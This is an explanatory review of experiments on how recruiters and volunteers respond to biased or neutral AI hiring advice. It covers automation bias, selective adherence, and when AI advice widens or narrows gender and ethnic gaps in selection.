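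One possible reason is that people had other complaints about the developer finalists. Across both groups, 38 people wanted younger applicants for the developer job, against 3 for the manager job. Few complaints for either job were openly about ethnicity. People asked for more previous experience in 101 of the 286 dissatisfied answers, and for applicants from different backgrounds in 44.

Dissatisfied people were much more likely to report a bias. Among people who had the biased tool, 52% of those dissatisfied with the manager selection said that it favoured Germans, compared with 23% of those who were satisfied. For the developer selection, the figures were 55% and 25%. The amount of editing did not predict who reported a bias for either job, although Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had expected people who edited the scores heavily to report one more often, because editing requires looking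 at the qualifications.

The researchers suggest that people may have corrected individual errors without seeing a pattern. Someone who finds two former deputy managers with different scores can make the scores equal without thinking about where either man's family comes from. Or participants may have seen the unequal treatment but not called it bias, because they thought of algorithms as neutral. For the final selection, the researchers propose that having to give a reason for being dissatisfied made people think harder about what was wrong.

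The ratings of the tool are some evidence against the idea that many people found errors one by one. People who had the biased tool but reported no bias in favour of Germans rated its performance 4.07 out of 5 and its fairness 3.80. People who had the unbiased tool rated it almost the same, at 4.03 and 3.67. Someone who had corrected several bad scores would presumably have rated the tool lower. However, people who reported no bias also had a better opinion of algorithms in general. They may have started out more trusting and lost some of that trust, which would hide the effect of finding errors.

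A simpler explanation for the missing link between editing and noticing is that the total amount of editing is a poor measure of correction. A participant who takes 10 points off every score edits a lot without reducing the bias, while raising only the two Turkish applicants' scores by 10 points removes the bias entirely with little editing. Testing whether people who notice a bias are better at correcting it would require comparing how far each person narrowed the gap between the matched applicants, which the published analysis does not do.

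The final selection may also have made the pattern easier to see, because it showed two finalists instead of eight sliders, and anyone who had raised a Turkish applicant's score would find that it had made no difference. But the question about bias came last, so some people may have been dissatisfied because they had noticed the bias, and others may have decided that the tool was biased when they looked back on a result they disliked.

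### Attitudes towards Turkish people

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach report some evidence of selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits their view of a group. They measured participants' positive feelings towards Turkish people, their negative feelings, and their beliefs about Turkish men as managers, then correlated each measure with how much participants edited the scores for each job. One of the six correlations was significant. People with warmer feelings made more changes to the manager scores, but this relationship accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

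This evidence is weak. If attitudes had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The amount of editing also doesn't show its direction, so a participant who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further would count as resisting the tool. The reported significance level matches a calculation over all 260 participants, but half of them used an unbiased tool and so had no bias to resist.

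The evidence on whether reviewers notice the bias has a similar weakness. People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to say that the tool had favoured Germans. But this analysis also included the unbiased group, for whom "no" was the correct answer. The model classified 73.5% of participants correctly, which is the same as the share who answered "no", so it did no better than predicting "no" for everyone.

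The participants may have had too little prejudice for selective adherence to appear. With the unbiased tool, their edits moved the scores about 1.7 points in the Turkish applicants' favour. Another experiment, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, also found that people working without AI were not generally reluctant to choose candidates of a foreign background, even though field research shows that Turkish people face particular discrimination in Germany. But when the AI recommended such a candidate, participants became less likely to choose that person, which the paper attributes to algorithm aversion.

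### Noticing without correcting

A reviewer can also recognise a bias and still act on it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. It predicted that three out of five men would repay on time, but only two out of five women. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each detail, including the applicant's gender, had contributed to the prediction.

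People who saw gender in the chart were better at recognising that the model was unfair, yet they approved fewer women than people without the chart did. Approvals of men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the chart helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them. The women in the loan data really were late more often, because the researchers had assigned genders to the records that way, so participants who followed the biased model made more accurate judgements. This differs from the hiring experiment, where the German and Turkish applicants were equally qualified.

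Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men and that this broke the four-fifths rule. Among people who could see applicants' gender but had no chart, learning this did not significantly change how fair they thought the model was or whom they approved.

Other participants saw the applicant's university instead of gender, and the model marked down graduates of women's colleges. Some were told that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. These disclosures made them more likely to call the model unfair, but did not make their decisions fairer without the chart. When people had both the disclosures and the chart, they approved more women and made fairer decisions. Goyal and colleagues argue that a general warning does not give people enough information to overturn a particular prediction. A recruiter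 would face the same difficulty if they knew that a tool disadvantages Turkish applicants but not whose score was wrong, or by how much.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also found a limited benefit in an experiment on parole decisions, where explanations about fairness slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

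Suspicion can also lead people to override an AI without improving the result. Participants in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) used AI recommendations to guess people's occupations from short biographies. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations highlighted gender rather than details relevant to the occupation, because they suspected gender bias. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. Goyal and colleagues add that people who thought the AI was unfair overrode it more, even when this made the outcome less fair.

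## Do human resources professionals resist biased recommendations better than volunteers?

There is little evidence that professionals resist biased recommendations better. In the largest experiment with professionals, they followed the AI much less closely than Wilson and colleagues' volunteers did. But they gave a discriminatory AI as much weight as a fair one, and its preferences still affected their choices. In an earlier French experiment, an algorithm's bad advice made professionals more likely to rank the weaker of two candidates first.

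### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The largest experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The Commission wanted to know whether people who discriminate with an AI's help do so deliberately or because they trust it too much or too little. Gaudeul and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, half from human resources and half from banking. They published the main results in their 2024 conference paper and a longer account in 2025.

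The 706 human resources staff came from commercial survey panels. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 46% had worked in the field for more than five years and 56% used decision-support software often or very often. About a third of the human resources panellists who started the survey failed questions about how the survey worked and could not continue.

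For each of the 12 choices, the screen listed both applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The two applicants usually differed in either gender or nationality. Human resources staff earned 4 points for every sum their chosen applicant had added up correctly, minus a 100-point wage paid to the applicant. Each 100 points was worth €4.30, so each extra correct sum earned them about 17 cents.

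The researchers randomly assigned 235 of the human resources staff to no AI, 235 to the "fair" AI and 236 to the "generic" one. Both AIs gave every applicant an overall grade on a five-step scale, from two minus signs to two plus signs, and also graded the separate characteristics. The generic AI gave gender high importance, in favor of men, and nationality low importance, in favor of Germans. The fair AI used only the other four characteristics.

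Participants could see the generic AI's bias. In one sample screen, the man has two plus signs beside his gender and the woman has two minus signs. The researchers also warned participants in this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would not. Participants then answered a comprehension question about whether the AI discriminated.

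The professionals had first stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Only 17% called gender irrelevant. The researchers displayed these preferences in the same table format as the AI's. This let them compare people's choices with their stated views, but it may have made choosing by gender seem like a normal part of the task.

### How closely the professionals followed the AI

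The overall grades of the two applicants in a pair differed by at most two steps. Even at two steps, professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The researchers had expected people to follow the fair AI more often than the generic one, but people did not. In EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early public account of the results, the Commission wrote that professionals had "largely ignored AI advice".

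Ignoring the AI's recommendations cost the human resources staff a little money. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are the full report's results for these staff, and the last is a new calculation based on the pay rules.

| AI | Correct sums by the applicants chosen | Correct sums by the applicants the AI recommended | Extra pay from always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – | – |
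| Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 | €0.22 |
| Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 | €0.84 |

Without AI, the professionals' choices were no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI barely improved them. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the small improvement to algorithm aversion. The table may overstate how well the AI would do with new people, because the researchers trained and checked their models on the same 528 applicants, a limitation they acknowledge.

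Another explanation is that the professionals made little use of anything on the screen. Across both professions, among people who chose without AI, an interview score one step better raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by only about 3 percentage points. The applicants' characteristics and their similarity to the person choosing accounted for about 3% of the variation in choices. Adding the preferences people had stated minutes earlier raised this to about 4%.

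Some participants may have clicked through the pairs without much thought. Others may have reasonably decided that age and income barely predict how fast someone can add. Both groups would have followed the AI only slightly even if they had nothing against algorithms. The task also gave human resources staff no chance to use what they know about judging careers and résumés, so it is a better test of their attitudes than of their expertise.

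The experiment also didn't include advice from a human expert, a comparison that would help to identify aversion to algorithms. The results therefore cannot show whether professionals would have followed a person more readily than the AI. The professionals got no feedback on their choices, so they never saw the AI make a mistake, which is what puts people off algorithms in the classic studies.

### How weak reliance still transmitted bias

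Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. When human resources staff and bankers were analysed together, an applicant's chance of being chosen was 4.2 percentage points higher if she was a woman competing with a man, all else being equal. In 100 such pairs, they would choose about 54 women and 46 men. The bankers showed no clear gender preference, so the figure for human resources staff alone was probably higher.

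German and Italian professionals differed in how often they chose candidates of each nationality. The same analysis implies that German professionals would choose an Italian over an otherwise equal German in about 44 of 100 pairs, and that Italian professionals would do so in about 51.

The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues state that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. Their longer analysis supports a more limited conclusion, that women lost their advantage overall but the preference clearly reversed only among male professionals. The grades for gender influenced choices only marginally, while those for nationality had a clearer effect, and professionals with the generic AI chose fewer Italians.

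Women also lost their advantage with the fair AI, although it did not grade gender. The overall grade may have given people another reason to choose, so that a weak preference affected their choices less. The professionals had rated gender as the least important of the six characteristics. German professionals still preferred Germans when they used the fair AI.

The generic AI had little influence on individual choices, but it could still change the balance between groups because it consistently favoured men and Germans. People's own reasons for choosing varied and partly cancelled out over thousands of pairs.

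The researchers show the size of these shifts only in graphs, but a simplified example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that professionals with the fair AI choose 500 women in 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. The generic AI then gives the man the better grade in every pair, and professionals follow it 55% of the time. They choose 450 women and 550 men. With the fair AI as the baseline, pass-through is

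(45 − 50) ÷ (0 − 50) = 0.10

The impact ratio is 450 ÷ 550 = 0.82, just above the 0.8 threshold used as a warning sign in the United States. If applicants had to get through two such rounds, the ratio would fall to 0.67. Weak reliance on a biased AI therefore greatly reduces the harm but does not make it negligible, especially when only one person in each pair can go forward.

### Whether people followed the AI when it agreed with them

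Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence. The evidence for this is mixed. The generic AI moved male professionals further towards men than it moved female professionals. For nationality, the full report contains two contradictory statements: that the AI's preference for Germans had more effect on Italian professionals, and that it had more effect on German ones.

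A better test uses the preferences that people stated at the start. Those who said they preferred women chose more women than those who said they preferred men, and this difference was about as large with the generic AI as with the fair AI or no AI. If people had followed the generic AI mainly when it agreed with them, the difference would have grown, because the AI would have pushed those who preferred men further toward men and had little effect on the others. The generic AI seems instead to have shifted everyone by a similar small amount, as a weak form of automation bias would.

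The same result bears on a worry, which the researchers take from a 2023 paper by T. A. Khan, that a fair and accurate AI could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and the employer hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. An accurate AI shows that the difference is only 1, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge the two as 8 and 5 and hire the woman.

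People's stated preferences did not affect their choices more with the fair AI than without it, which suggests that they did not use the AI to discriminate more precisely. But people who hardly use an AI cannot use it in this way, so this could still happen where reviewers rely on one heavily.

### What the warning changed

The warning about the generic AI had no visible effect. Human resources staff rated the AI's fairness at about 3 out of 4 on average, and those with the generic AI did not rate it significantly lower than those with the fair one. What people said about relying on the AI also did not predict whether they followed it. These professionals tended to say they had relied on the AI when they had mostly ignored it, whereas some of Wilson and colleagues' volunteers had called the recommendations unimportant while apparently following them.

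This result is more discouraging than that of Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, where disclosing a hidden bias made decisions fairer if participants could also see how the model had used each detail. The professionals had both kinds of information and still gave the generic AI as much weight as others gave the fair one.

However, everyone who used the generic AI received a warning, so professionals might have followed it more without one. The warning cannot be the main reason for the low reliance, because people relied just as little on the AI that the researchers had described as fair.

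Some professionals may not have seen much wrong with discriminating in this setting. When the researchers asked whether choosing an applicant by gender was acceptable in the survey, the average answer from human resources staff was close to "rarely" rather than "never". The task was a one-off exercise about adding numbers, and the professionals might be stricter at work, where they would have to answer for a discriminatory choice.

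### What the professionals said afterwards

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that their work could also make them more willing to accept biased recommendations. The interviewees repeated part of the experiment while thinking aloud, then learned how the AI had reached its grades. Several put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One asked whether to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI.

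*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission, EU Policy Lab, 2025) states that professionals often put company interests above fairness. Its 13 interviews are weak evidence for such a general claim about recruiters. All the interviewees had volunteered, and the full report gives conflicting counts of their professions, with nine in human resources in one table but only four in another. The remark about making money came from someone in banking, while an Italian in human resources described non-discrimination as more or less an obligation in recruitment.

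The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In follow-up workshops, seven of them asked for the reasons behind the grades and for a finer scale, such as 0 to 100. They said they would trust the AI more if they could see how its past recommendations had turned out. This suggests that they relied on the AI so little partly because they were cautious with an unfamiliar tool, and that they might rely on it more if they used it every day.

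The professionals especially doubted that an AI could judge an interview, and they believed that a person was better at seeing how an applicant's circumstances fit together. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that the AI may have been better at this. It could take account of how characteristics combine, but the display meant to help professionals understand it used separate plus and minus signs. These made the AI look as if it simply added the characteristics up, which may have given professionals a mistaken reason to dismiss it.

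### When the algorithm recommends the weaker candidate

Wilson and colleagues' experiment did not show whether people would pass over a better candidate because an AI preferred a worse one. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, had already tested this with 694 people in France who screened applications as part of their work. Half had at least three years' screening experience.

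The vacancy was for a human resources manager, a job many participants would know well. Each participant read two short résumés, one that matched the job description and one that was weaker in work experience, education, foreign languages and management skills. The researchers randomly gave participants no recommendation, a right one or a wrong one. The recommendations came from either the head of a recruitment agency or software made by a fictional start-up, HR Predict.

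Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, including when the advice was wrong. However, they followed the algorithm's wrong advice more often. Without advice, 35.8% put the weaker candidate first. The share was 40% when the human expert wrongly recommended that candidate, which is not a clear difference, and 55.4% when the algorithm did.

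Right advice from the algorithm helped much less than wrong advice hurt. The published percentages imply that a little under 70% of people put the better candidate first when the algorithm recommended that person, compared with 64% without advice. Right advice therefore raised the share by about 5 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by about 20. Participants' scores for the two résumés show the same imbalance.

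The pass-through formula can also be applied to the weaker candidate instead of a group. For the algorithm's wrong advice, it gives

(55.4 − 35.8) ÷ (100 − 35.8) = 0.31

and for the human expert's, 0.07. Professionals thus moved almost a third of the way towards a bad recommendation from a source they claimed to trust less.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux do not attribute all of this to automation bias. More than a third of participants chose the weaker candidate without any advice, so the difference between the résumés cannot have been obvious to everyone. Participants may also have thought that the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. The form of the advice could matter too. The human expert's advice came as excerpts from a telephone conversation, while the software ranked candidates by how well they matched the job description, and this ranking may have looked more exact.

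The experiment varied the candidates' qualifications but not their race or gender, so it shows how professionals respond to bad recommendations rather than biased ones. Professionals might be more alert if the algorithm's mistakes always hurt the same group. But a reviewer who handles one vacancy at a time would see each mistake separately, much as these participants did.

### What professional experience changes

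Pass-through was 0.67 to 0.81 for volunteers under severe bias, about 0.3 for the French professionals and perhaps 0.1 for those in Italy and Germany. This difference can't be credited to experience, because volunteers in the professionals' place might have ignored the AI just as much. Wilson and colleagues' volunteers lost nothing by following a recommendation, while the French professionals could see that one candidate was better qualified. The professionals in Italy and Germany had a small financial stake, an unfamiliar task and, if they used the generic AI, an explicit warning.

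Comparisons of more and less experienced people within one study avoid most of these problems, and they provide no evidence that experience protects against bad advice. Experience made no detectable difference among Wilson and colleagues' volunteers. In the French study, people who had screened more applications over more years were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice. This result is tentative, since the analysis was exploratory and appears to include everyone who saw the algorithm's advice, even people who could not make this mistake because it had recommended the better candidate to them. Gaudeul and colleagues recorded how long people had worked in their profession, but their published analysis does not compare the choices of newer and more experienced staff.

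*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports the same weakness in five experiments on personnel selection, with a total of 1,403 students and human resources employees. In all five, participants failed to dismiss wrong advice and made worse decisions as a result. Explaining the AI's advice with heatmaps or charts did not solve the problem. It made little difference whether the advice came from a person or an AI, so the French professionals' greater susceptibility to an algorithm may not be typical.

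Experience with recommendation software may affect attitudes more than choices. French professionals who already used it at work trusted the algorithm's advice less than those who did not, but the study does not show that they were better at resisting biased recommendations.

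## When does AI advice widen gender gaps in selection, and when does it narrow them?

AI advice tends to narrow a gender gap when the advice is less skewed than the reviewers' own choices, and to widen it when the advice is more skewed. How far the gap moves depends on how much the reviewers rely on the advice. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment on race, volunteers chose white and non-white candidates about equally often without AI, so there was almost no gap for the advice to narrow. In several experiments on gender, people favoured men or women before they saw any advice, so the advice could widen or narrow the gap.

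### Two models and the same biographies

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model's bias carries over to the people it advises. In August and September 2019, online workers in the United States each read eight short professional biographies taken from the web. They had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four worked in an occupation that software often confuses with it, such as physician. Each group of four contained two women and two men. The researchers removed names as far as they could, but pronouns still revealed each person's gender.

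Some workers chose without AI advice, while others saw four of the eight biographies marked as an AI's recommendations. These recommendations came from one of three sources. The word-count model (a "bag of words") gives each word in a biography a weight for or against an occupation, regardless of word order. The neural model combines the words in ways that are much harder to trace. The third source picked biographies at random. The screen looked the same for all three sources, and workers did not learn which kind of model they had.

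Unlike the choice between equally qualified candidates, this task has right answers, so the researchers could measure bias as a difference in accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of people who really work in the occupation whom the reviewer picks. The bias measure is

gap = true positive rate for women − true positive rate for men

The table gives each gap as the selection rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points, so a negative gap favours men. If reviewers pick 60 of every 100 female surgeons and 66 of every 100 male ones, the gap is −6. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between women and men.

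| Occupation | People alone | Neural model | People with neural model | Word-count model | People with word-count model | People with random advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Paralegal | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* | +7 |
| Physician | −2 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* | −13* |
| Professor | +2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
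| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | +3 |

People working alone were better at recognising female paralegals and teachers than male ones. With the neural model's advice, neither difference remained significant. With the word-count model's advice, the gap for paralegals grew, and surgeons showed a significant advantage for men that people working alone had not shown. Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural model reduced human bias and that the word-count model seemed to induce it.

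The table supports part of this. Each figure for people is based on about 400 women and 400 men, so its margin of error is roughly 7 points, and the margin for a difference between two figures is about 9. For surgeons, the change from −6 to −16 only just exceeds that. The neural model's improvements, from 9 to 3 for paralegals and from 10 to 2 for teachers, are within that margin, so those gaps may not have changed even though they stopped being significant. The evidence for a difference between the two models is stronger. People who used the word-count model had a gap 13 points further towards men for surgeons, and 12 points further towards women for paralegals, than people who used the neural model.

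Peng and colleagues describe the neural model as free of significant bias, but their figures show significant gender gaps for it in three of the six occupations. Among surgeons, men had a 13-point advantage when the advice was random, almost as large as with the word-count model, although the random recommendations hardly favoured men. Chance could explain this advantage, but it could also have contributed to the one with the word-count model.

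### Why people accepted the word-count model's mistakes

Both models made people more accurate. Without a model's help, people found between 52% and 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation, where guessing would find 50%. The neural model raised this to between 61% and 70%, and the word-count model to between 66% and 75%. The models alone scored between 78% and 89%, so people would have done better by copying them.

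The word-count model helped people more because they followed it more, but they also followed its mistakes. When it was wrong about a biography, they agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural model's mistakes and 56% to 67% for random advice.

Even the random advice influenced people's decisions. People working alone misjudged between 39% and 48% of the biographies, so they would have agreed with wrong random marks about that often by coincidence. When shown the advice, they agreed with well over half of the wrong marks. Average accuracy still stayed about the same, because random marks are right as often as they are wrong and the good and bad influences largely cancelled out.

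Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the word-count model because they could make sense of it. The model relies on simple associations, such as that a biography mentioning "patients" and "operations" probably belongs to a surgeon. Workers might recognise this logic in the recommendations and defer to it, while the neural model's choices would seem arbitrary. This is conjecture, because the workers saw no explanations or confidence ratings, and the researchers did not ask what they thought of the recommendations.

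A rival explanation is that the word-count model made the mistakes people would have made anyway. The researchers checked how often each model's choices matched those of people working alone, and found no significant difference between the two models. But that comparison covers all the biographies, and most of the models' recommendations were right, so it could miss a similarity that exists only in the mistakes, where the difference in trust appeared.

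If the conjecture is correct, a model that people understand better would also pass on more of its bias. Peng and colleagues advise against choosing opaque models to avoid this. They would prefer that employers make reviewers justify their decisions where there is a risk of bias.

### Technology workers and a score that favoured neither sex

The best evidence that AI advice can reduce human bias comes from *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024). The researchers advertised a real web developer job in the United States and used a commercial tool to score applicants' written answers to five interview questions. They then paid 507 technology workers, 84% of whom had been involved in hiring, to rate the applicants from 0 to 100. Each reviewer rated two women and two men, and knew that the ratings would help decide who got the job.

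The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to one of three versions of the task. In the first, reviewers saw each applicant's answers, education, experience and first name. In the second, they also saw the AI's score. In the third, they saw neither the name nor the score.

Reviewers who saw names but no AI score gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6, a gap of 2.9 points. When the researchers hid the names, the gap was 0.2 points, so reviewers' knowledge of gender appears to explain nearly all of the original gap. When reviewers saw both names and AI scores, men scored 1.1 points higher, which was not significantly different from zero. The AI had given men 30 points on average and women 32, and this difference was not significant either.

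Avery and colleagues conclude that the AI score removed the gender gap, but their data do not quite establish this for the average applicant. The gap was almost two thirds smaller among reviewers who saw the score, though the difference between the two groups of reviewers was not significant (p = 0.22). The group with AI scores was also smaller and its ratings varied far more, so a real gap would have been harder to detect there.

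The evidence is stronger for the highest ratings, which matter most when an employer can hire only a few people. Without AI scores, men were about 8 percentage points more likely than women to receive a rating in the top tenth. With AI scores, there was no significant difference, and the change in the gap was significant (p = 0.02).

Only 8% of reviewers' ratings were within 5 points of the tool's score. But their average rating fell from 73 to 56 when they could see the tool's scores, which averaged 31, so they moved about 40% of the way towards the tool's average. In Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process*, Leibbrandt interprets this as recruiters using AI "as an aid and anchor", where an anchor is a starting figure that pulls later estimates towards it. If reviewers start from similar figures for women and men, their own preferences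 affect the final ratings less.

Reviewers still showed some preference for men. They were about 6 percentage points more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than to rate a man below his.

### Who changed their ratings

The narrowing came mostly from reviewers with a low opinion of women's technical skills. After the task, the researchers asked reviewers whether men or women in the general population are better at web development, and about 40% clearly favoured men. These reviewers rated women 5.6 points below men without AI scores, but the gap was only 0.6 points with them. Among the other reviewers, the gap was 1.6 points without AI scores and 1.3 with them.

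We would expect this if neutral advice corrects only those who need correcting. It also counts against selective adherence, because the reviewers who expected women to be worse did not dismiss scores that contradicted that expectation. This evidence is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis, and they asked about beliefs only after the ratings, so seeing the AI's scores may have changed some reviewers' answers. The reviewers who expected women to be worse also strayed further from the AI's scores overall than others did, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that they relied on the AI more.

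Other experiments found people less willing to give up a gender preference. In Peng, Nushi and colleagues' *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), more than 4,900 online workers each chose four of eight fictional candidates to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates' genders and varied how many were women. Showing equal numbers of women and men removed the gender skew in people's choices for some occupations. For nannies and for obstetricians and gynaecologists, the skew persisted even when most candidates on the list were of the less favoured gender.

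The order of a list can act as a recommendation too. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) had 1,079 online workers play employers on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with errands. The participants chose four of ten people for each of three jobs: shopping, staffing an event and helping someone move house. Seven of the ten were men, and most of the women appeared in the lower half of the site's ranking. A "fair" ranking moved women up the list to reflect their share of the site's workers, about 42%.

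The fair ranking generally increased the number of women chosen, but the increase was smaller where employers had a persistent gender preference for the job. It had no apparent effect where they already chose women and men at equal rates. Some employers also followed their own ideas of fairness, knowingly passing over one group for one job and making up for it in another. A ranking of a single list can't account for these choices across jobs.

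These results seem to conflict with those from the technology reviewers, among whom the strongest doubters changed the most. The two groups may have had different kinds of preference. Someone who thinks women are worse at web development holds a belief about ability, and a good score is evidence against it. Someone who wants a female nanny or gynaecologist may not doubt that men can do the job, in which case evidence of men's ability would not change that preference. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

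### How the same reliance can help or harm

Pass-through makes the condition exact. Rearranging the formula and using gaps instead of selection rates gives

assisted gap = unaided gap + pass-through × (AI's gap − unaided gap)

When the pass-through is between 0 and 1, the assisted gap lies between the reviewers' own gap and the AI's. The table applies this to five cases from the two main experiments. Gaps are women minus men, in percentage points for the biographies and in rating points for the web developers. The last column is a new calculation.

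| Reviewers' task and advice | Unaided gap | AI's gap | Assisted gap | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals, word-count model | +9 | +23 | +15 | 0.43 |
| Teachers, word-count model | +10 | +4 | +7 | 0.50 |
| Surgeons, word-count model | −6 | −16 | −16 | 1.00 |
| Teachers, neural model | +10 | +3 | +2 | 1.14 |
| Web developers, commercial tool | −2.9 | +2 | −1.1 | 0.37 |

The first two rows show most clearly that AI advice can widen a gap in one case and narrow it in another, even if reviewers rely on it equally. In both, the model was the same, and the reviewers started with nearly the same preference for women and moved about halfway towards the model. The gap grew by 6 points for paralegals, where the model was more skewed than the reviewers, and shrank by 3 points for teachers, where it was less skewed. The figures are imprecise, so the two pass-through values could differ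 by much more than they appear to.

Relying more on AI advice therefore makes selection fairer only if the advice is fairer than the reviewer. If an employer trained its recruiters to trust a neutral tool, the gender gap would narrow further, but the same training with a heavily skewed tool would widen it.

Advice that favours the group reviewers disfavour can reverse the gap and even make it larger. Suppose reviewers favour men by 6 points and pass-through is 0.4. A tool that favours women by 9 points would bring the gap to zero. A tool that favours women by 30 points would leave women ahead by 8.4 points, a larger gap than the original.

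Some results do not fit the formula. For paralegals, people alone had a gap of 9 points and the neural model had a gap of 11, so combining the two should have produced a gap between 9 and 11. With the model's advice, however, the gap was 3. The result for surgeons with random advice departed from the formula in the other direction. Both departures are within the margin of error, but they could also mean that advice changes how people assess the candidates, as well as adding a second opinion. Another hint of this is that the professionals in Italy and Germany lost some of their slight preference for women even with an AI that did not consider gender.

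When there are right answers, the accuracy of the advice also affects the gender gap. A model that correctly identified every surgeon would have no gap, and neither would anyone who followed it. Peng and colleagues accounted for this by comparing people's results with those expected from a simple mixture of human and model accuracy. For surgeons, people were still less biased than expected with the neural model and more biased than expected with the word-count model. When candidates are equally good, accuracy cannot reduce a gap, so only the direction and size of the advice's skew matter.

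### Whether real tools are more or less skewed than people

Whether AI advice widens or narrows gender gaps depends on who would otherwise be choosing, so an audit of the software alone can't predict its effect. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to test several mid-sized language models that anyone can download and run. For each advertisement, they asked the model whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. They recommended women less often in occupations dominated by men and more often in those associated with women. Following such a model would make a recruiter with the same stereotypes more biased if the recruiter's own bias were weaker than the model's, and less biased if it were stronger.

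Comparisons of people and software on the same applicants are more useful, but their results conflict. In Avery, Ip and colleagues' *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately assessed 1,019 recorded interviews for three technology jobs. The tool scored women 0.25 standard deviations above men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 below, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Shortlisting by the AI's scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found the reverse on a Danish job portal, where recruiters produced more gender-balanced lists than the AI.

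The recruiters in the interview study never saw the AI's scores, so the study shows how much AI advice could have changed their ratings, not whether it would have. If they had moved towards the AI's scores as much as the web-developer reviewers did, with a pass-through of 0.37, women and men would have received almost equal ratings. If they had copied the scores, women would have led by more than men originally did.

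That would be an improvement only if the women really were stronger applicants. In the study, the AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job a year later and how senior that job was. This makes it less likely that the tool simply scored women too high, but does not rule it out, because scores can predict careers well overall and still be too high for one group.

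### Who applies in the first place

A tool can also change the gap before any reviewer sees a candidate, by attracting or deterring applicants. In the other half of their 2024 study, Avery and colleagues invited 726 people who had expressed interest in the web developer job to complete a written interview, telling some that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would. Among those told a hiring team would assess them, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. Among those told AI would, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. Women made up 29% of the final applicants with AI and 22% with a hiring team, but that difference was not statistically significant.

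In a separate survey of people in the technology industry, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a human evaluator than from an AI, which may explain the result.

Later experiments did not find the same attraction. Awad, Balafoutas and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Debiasing on Applicant Quality*, studied the application decisions of 1,002 Americans who faced a human or AI evaluator, either ordinary or "debiased". Replacing the human with an AI did not change the gender balance of applicants. Debiasing either evaluator increased the share of women among applicants without reducing the number of good applicants. The experiment ended when people decided whether to apply, so it does not show how reviewers would have used the AI's advice.

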